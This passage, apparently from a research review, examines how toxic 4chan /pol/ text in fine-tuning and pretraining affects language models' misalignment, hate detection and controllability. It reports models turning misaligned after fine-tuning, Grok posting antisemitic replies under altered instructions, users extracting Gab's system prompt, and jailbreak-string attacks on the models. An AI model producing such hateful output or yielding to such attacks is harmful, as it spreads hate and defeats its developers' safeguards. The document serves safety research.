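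Next, they searched one million web pages for those that most activated such features. The pages included stories about villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic or political blog posts. For three of the features, the researchers selected 1,000 pages each and turned them into training examples in two ways. In one version, they added a suitable user request and cleaned up the page, but kept its content and tone. In the other, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration for a new request and answer. For Gemma 3 27B, at the same training speed, the results were:

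| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Cleaned-up web pages written by people | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New answers inspired by the same pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The web pages mostly made the model incoherent. This may hide part of their effect, because an incoherent answer could not count as misaligned. The gap is smaller among coherent answers, of which 6.7% were misaligned after training on web pages and 11.5% after training on the new answers.

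Fine-tuning on new answers inspired by random web pages produced 4.0% misalignment, so the subject of the pages mattered as well as the form. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the model-written answers had more effect because they read like a chatbot's or because people's writing differs in some other way. Testing human-written answers on the same subjects would help settle this.

One possibility they raise is that fine-tuning teaches a model to play a character it could already imitate when it acts as an assistant. If so, the format of /pol/ data would matter. A /pol/ thread has many posters and no assistant, so a model could learn to imitate the posters without learning that an assistant should behave like them. Training on the same posts presented as a chatbot's answers might produce a much more harmful model. Neither Vetter and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this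 with /pol/ posts.

*The Moltbook Files* reports on models trained on ordinary forum text. The models answered each question from Betley and colleagues' study ten times, and another language model judged the answers. Alignment fell to between 70% and 80% after training on Moltbook, and training on Reddit had a similar effect. An experiment on /pol/ posts would therefore need a comparison with less hateful forum posts to tell whether hate, rather than forum text in general, caused any change.

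Filtering a model's pretraining data may not protect it from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different data, including one pretrained on filtered text. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports misaligned all four.

### Training models to detect hate

The effect of hateful training text also depends on what the model is trained to do with it. GPT-4chan learned to write the next post, while a classifier learns to label posts as hateful or harmless.

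*PersonaHate* (2026) uses hate speech that language models wrote while playing different personas. Further training on this text raised the average F1 of each of the four existing classifiers in the experiment by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. The average F1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model without specialised training in detecting hate, rose from 9.1% to 67.4%. The models became better at recognising hate, but these results don't show whether they also became more likely to write it.

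A model that imitates hate speech can also help detect it. In his documentation for GPT-4chan, Kilcher proposes comparing the probabilities that GPT-4chan and GPT-J give a piece of text. If GPT-4chan gives the text a much higher probability, the text probably resembles a /pol/ post. He reported promising early results, but the comparison could also flag harmless board slang.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a hate speech dataset to help rewrite toxic text, then fine-tuned other models on the cleaned-up version. The toxic model was used to prepare data and did not need to converse with users.

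### Hateful output from instructions

A chatbot can also produce hate speech because of its system prompt, the instructions that developers usually give it before the user's message. Changing the prompt can alter the chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without further training.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the cause was a change to the code and instructions around the model, not to the model itself. For about 16 hours, Grok had run with instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok repeat extremist views from other users' posts.

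Grok could write such replies only because it had learned the language and ideas in training, but its instructions helped determine when it used them. xAI could remove those instructions the same day. The behavior GPT-4chan learned from /pol/ is stored in its weights, so its users cannot remove it by deleting an instruction.

Gab launched its own chatbots in January 2024, including one that played Hitler. In February, Wired reported that several of them denied or questioned the Holocaust. Users later got Gab's default chatbot, Arya, to reveal its system prompt, which instructed it to believe that the Holocaust was exaggerated, climate change was a scam and the 2020 US election was rigged. Those instructions could explain such answers even if Gab had never trained a model on its users' posts.

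## What happens when such text is part of pretraining

GPT-4chan was fine-tuned on /pol/ posts, but such posts can also be a small part of pretraining data. Filtering toxic text out of that data makes a base model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. In one set of small experiments, researchers pretrained some models partly on 4chan posts and others without them. After both groups were steered or post-trained, the models that had seen 4chan posts were less toxic. Nobody appears to have repeated those experiments at a larger scale.

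### What filtering does to a base model

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To study toxicity, they took a version of C4 made without its usual word blocklist and scored every document with Perspective. They then removed the documents that scored above a cut-off and pretrained a new model on the rest.

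The more they removed, the less toxic text the models wrote. But the models also became worse at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples, and at answering questions on most unrelated subjects:

| Documents removed | Text remaining | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
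| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models trained on filtered text may have scored lower on question answering because they had less text to learn from. This is probably not the whole explanation, because scores rose by 1.2% when the researchers instead filtered C4 for quality and kept 73% of the text.

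The filter may also have removed useful text. Toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, and a quality classifier rated them higher than the least toxic ones. In the Pile, the books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also some of the best writing. Leaving out the books made a model less toxic but lowered its question-answering scores by 2.7%. Leaving out the sources classed as social, which made up only about 1% of the Pile, had little effect on toxicity or question answering.

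The models that identified toxicity best were pretrained on data from which researchers had removed the least toxic documents. The researchers recommend this kind of filter to anyone building a model for moderation.

Filtering training data similarly helps image generators, though the benefit may not last. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained on filtered data produced fewer unsafe images, with almost no loss of quality. Later fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe images again, even when all the fine-tuning data was safe.

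Developers still filter their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other unsuitable material before pretraining, then using a separately trained safety model to help shape the final model.

### Why toxic text might make a model easier to control

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a base model's toxicity matters less than how much of it remains afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model pretrained on more toxic text would be easier to make non-toxic later.

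Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, which is why activation steering works. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and pushing the activity along one also moves it along others. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for unrelated concepts, and steering away from toxicity would damage those concepts too.

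Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, then:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i · v_j| among all other features j

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. The formula ignores the sign because two opposite directions interfere with each other just as much as two identical ones.

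Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, as lines 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. It could instead place one line 75 degrees from both of the others, which reduces that feature's entanglement to 0.26. The other two lines would then be only 30 degrees apart, with an entanglement of 0.87.

With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the highest entanglement of any feature must be at least:

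√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For three features in two dimensions this gives 0.5, so even spacing is the best possible arrangement.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy model with four layers and four dimensions. Its training data came from three Markov chains, which choose each symbol at random based on the one before it. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature. For these 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum of √(8/44), or about 0.43.

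They then made one chain rarer than the others in the training data, trained the model ten times on each mixture, and measured entanglement. The common chains' features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. The rare chain's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward the others' average as the researchers added more of that chain's data.

In this tiny model, a feature became easier to separate from the rest when it was more common in the training data. The researchers suspected that toxicity in a filtered corpus such as C4 is like the tiny model's rare chain.

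### Pretraining on C4 and 4chan

To test this on language, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and, as the toxic text, the /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had released. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from none to 25% of the mixture, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They warned that 25% was deliberately excessive. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

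The posts had little effect on the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text. The average on eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. The models also became steadily better at judging whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, which fits the results of Longpre and colleagues.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained one for each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, using about 7,200 ToxiGen statements for training and another 1,800 for testing. The probes were on average between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The 4chan model also had more heads with very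 high probe accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering changes only the most accurate heads.

These results show that toxicity was easier to read from the 4chan model, but they don't show that it was less entangled, because a direction can be easy to read and still overlap with others. The researchers did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B as they had in the toy model, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has.

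They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list contains "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The model may have learned to associate Jews with abuse because posters on /pol/ so often mention them abusively. Steering away from such a direction could make a model avoid the subject of Jews altogether, which would improve its toxicity score.

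### Results after steering and post-training

The main test was whether the 4chan models were easier to detoxify. The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored what it wrote with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. They tried several treatments:

- **Prompting:** an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content.
- **Steering:** a shift in the activity of 30 attention heads, at one of three strengths.
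- **Supervised fine-tuning:** further training on examples of good answers.
- **DPO (direct preference optimisation):** a way of learning from preferences between pairs of answers.

To check for damage, they also measured each model's loss on ordinary web pages. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10% 4chan text:

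| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 4chan: ToxiGen | 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
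| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. On ToxiGen prompts, steered models were least toxic when 10% of their pretraining data came from 4chan. With more 4chan text, they became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

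The 4chan model's most striking figure, 2.6, came after strong steering, which also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 before steering. The clean model's loss after strong steering was only 2.88. The same steering strength therefore did more damage to the 4chan model, so comparing the two models within a row makes the 4chan model look better than it should.

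It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With weak steering, the losses are almost equal (2.63 and 2.65), and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests. Stronger steering noticeably damages both models. The 4chan model's loss with medium steering (2.85) is close to the clean model's with strong steering (2.88), and at these settings the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

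The difference between the tests may arise because the researchers trained their probes for attention heads on ToxiGen statements. If they also used those statements to choose the heads and directions for steering, the method would work best on ToxiGen prompts.

The DPO result is better evidence for the researchers' claim than the steering results. The losses were nearly equal, at 2.71 and 2.73, yet the 4chan model was less toxic by 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO is also closer to what developers do, since preference learning is a standard part of post-training. Steering is less common, and *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which it performed poorly against prompting and fine-tuning.

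Supervised fine-tuning more than removed the effect of the 4chan text. Before fine-tuning, the 4chan model did worse than the model trained without that text, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 points on RealToxicityPrompts. Afterward, the 4chan model did better by about 2 points on each test.

The researchers also attacked the models with a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests for both models. Strong steering lowered this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With only 200 requests, that gap could easily be due to chance. The 4chan model had also lost more of its general ability, which may have made it less capable of giving a harmful answer.

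### What the experiment leaves open

Only 37% of the posts in the 4chan dataset score above 0.5 on Perspective, although Li and colleagues describe 4chan as "(almost) completely toxic data". If those posts are about as long as the others, they make up less than 4% of a corpus that is 10% 4chan text. The clean text, from C4, also contains some hate, because C4's word blocklist misses hate written in ordinary words.

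The two sources differ in more than toxicity. Posts on /pol/ are short, informal replies full of slang, while most C4 documents are ordinary web pages. The models may have benefited from seeing forum conversation of any kind, or the distinctive style of /pol/ may have made /pol/-like text easier to suppress in post-training. Adding the same amount of text from a civil forum would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not try this.

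Relying on Perspective is another weakness, because a model that switched from slurs to polite conspiracy theories might appear to have improved. Anyone who repeats the experiment after Perspective closes will also have to rescore the original models' output with another tool to compare the results directly.

Finally, the models were small and trained only briefly. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that models become steerable gradually during pretraining, at different points for different concepts. A clean model trained for much longer might develop an equally usable direction for toxicity from the small amount of toxic text in its corpus, and adding 4chan posts would then have no benefit. The advantage might instead grow with scale.

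Larger models can become less toxic without deliberate training on 4chan text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested a method for this on base models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, checks which changes make the model's continuation less toxic, and moves the prompt in that direction. It stops once the toxicity score falls below 0.5, usually after fewer than four rounds. It reduced toxicity, as measured by Perspective, in all the models they studied.

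### How much of a modern corpus /pol/ could fill

A model developer could not easily reach 10% with real /pol/ posts. Papasavva and colleagues released a dataset of 134.5 million posts. If the average post has 40 tokens, or about 30 words, the dataset has about 5.4 billion tokens. That would be about 0.18% of a corpus the size of Dolma, which has 3 trillion tokens.

The figure of 40 tokens is an assumption, but the experiment offers a rough check. The largest mixture had 5.6 billion more tokens than the smallest, and the additional text was all from 4chan. If that was the whole dataset, used once, the average post had about 42 tokens. Other assumptions do not change the conclusion:

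| Tokens per post | Size of the dataset | Share of 3 trillion tokens | Copies needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 billion | 0.11% | 89 |
| 40 | 5.4 billion | 0.18% | 56 |
| 100 | 13.5 billion | 0.45% | 22 |

Even the smallest dose in the experiment, 5%, is nearly 30 times the central estimate. The results therefore don't show what happens when a developer leaves the /pol/ dataset in a large corpus, or that removing it would make the finished model harder to control.

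In a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, the toxicity filter applied to ordinary web pages probably matters more than the /pol/ dataset. A filter that removed 5.5% of tokens, the lower of the two removal rates for Dolma's toxicity classifiers, would take out 165 billion, about 30 times the size of the /pol/ dataset.

Even a small share of the pretraining data can have an effect, especially late in training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers added 500 million tokens, less than a tenth of the estimated size of the /pol/ dataset, of artificial text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding it near the end of pretraining changed the base models' behaviour more than spreading such text throughout. But this text described the kind of behaviour the researchers tested. Posts on /pol/ are mostly about other subjects, so the same amount might have less effect.

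### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Developers can do more with harmful text than leave it as it is or remove it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several other options on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used far more training text than Li and colleagues did, and a broader definition of harm that included fraud, hacking and violence as well as discrimination.

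Classifiers first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model then rewrote moderately harmful pages, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The most harmful pages were turned into lessons about ethics and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.

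They also added a warning tag at random points in harmful text. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag when harmful text is likely. While the model writes, a search program can compare possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, after which nearly all of them refused harmful requests. The differences appeared after a further round of fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which can weaken a model's refusals:

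| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and the search program | About 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than training with no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never seen harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. This is consistent with the argument that exposure helps, but the gap is only 5 points, and the test did not measure whether the model wrote hateful text unprompted.

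The rest of the table weakens the case for raw 4chan posts. The model trained with rewritten pages did better than the one trained with unfiltered text, so a model may be able to learn about hate from text that explains it. *Detoxification for LLM* used its rewritten text to fine-tune models of up to 7 billion parameters, and nobody has directly compared raw /pol/ posts with rewritten ones in pretraining.

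In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later studied when to introduce these measures. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. The models saw only safe text until the researchers added the rewritten pages, refusals and other material, which they did at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the added material after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never got it was the least safe. With the search program, starting at the beginning worked best.

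This is the closest recent work to a larger version of the 4chan experiment, with more than 20 times as much training text, but it is not a replication. None of the four models was trained on raw harmful text. The model trained only on safe text also missed the refusals and ethics lessons, which could explain its poor result even if the lack of exposure to harmful text had no effect. Sam and colleagues found that probes separated safe from harmful text more clearly in models that got the new material earlier, similar to the better probe results in the 4chan models.

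Labels can also give developers more control without more toxic text. Castillo and colleagues explain why with a simple model of prediction. Suppose a corpus has several kinds of source, such as an encyclopedia and a forum. A model that has to infer the source from the text predicts:

p(next token | text so far) = the sum over sources of p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

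A few lines of forum abuse pasted into a prompt make the forum seem a more likely source of the text, so the model becomes more likely to continue in that style. If the developer identifies the source separately, the pasted lines have less influence.

Castillo and colleagues built a model with about 3 billion parameters and a separate channel for descriptions of the text it should write next. Prompt text cannot alter that channel. The model responded to steering more strongly than comparable open models did to prompting or activation steering, and it was harder to override with hostile prompts. Its pretraining text came from a collection of educational web pages, so it became easy to steer in general without large amounts of forum abuse. Steering it away from hate specifically could still require some examples of hate.

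### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous scientific knowledge than against toxicity. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject but had little effect on their scores on general tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even by fine-tuning on as many as 300 million tokens of relevant text.

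O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what a model needs to learn. To explain how to modify a virus, a model needs precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so filtering can remove them. To insult someone or agree to a harmful request, it needs only a general way of responding, which filtering may not remove because the model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

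They offered this as speculation, then ran a small test on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits their suggestion, but they warned that results from such small models might not hold for larger ones.

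Posts on /pol/ probably teach a model both facts and tendencies. The meaning of a new code word is a fact that may appear on few other sites, so filtering out the posts could keep a model from learning it. The model would then be less able to use the word, but also less able to recognise it when moderating content. Contempt for a group is a tendency that a model can learn from many other sources. A user can also supply examples of it in a prompt, as Hartvigsen and colleagues did when they used GPT-3 to generate the ToxiGen dataset.

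The filtering method also matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine by removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced its performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

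The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford do not think this contradicts the results on toxicity. A model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, whereas hateful text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless training text. A token filter could remove slurs from a /pol/ post, but a sentence calling everyone from the northern islands a born liar contains no word that a developer could safely remove from the whole corpus.
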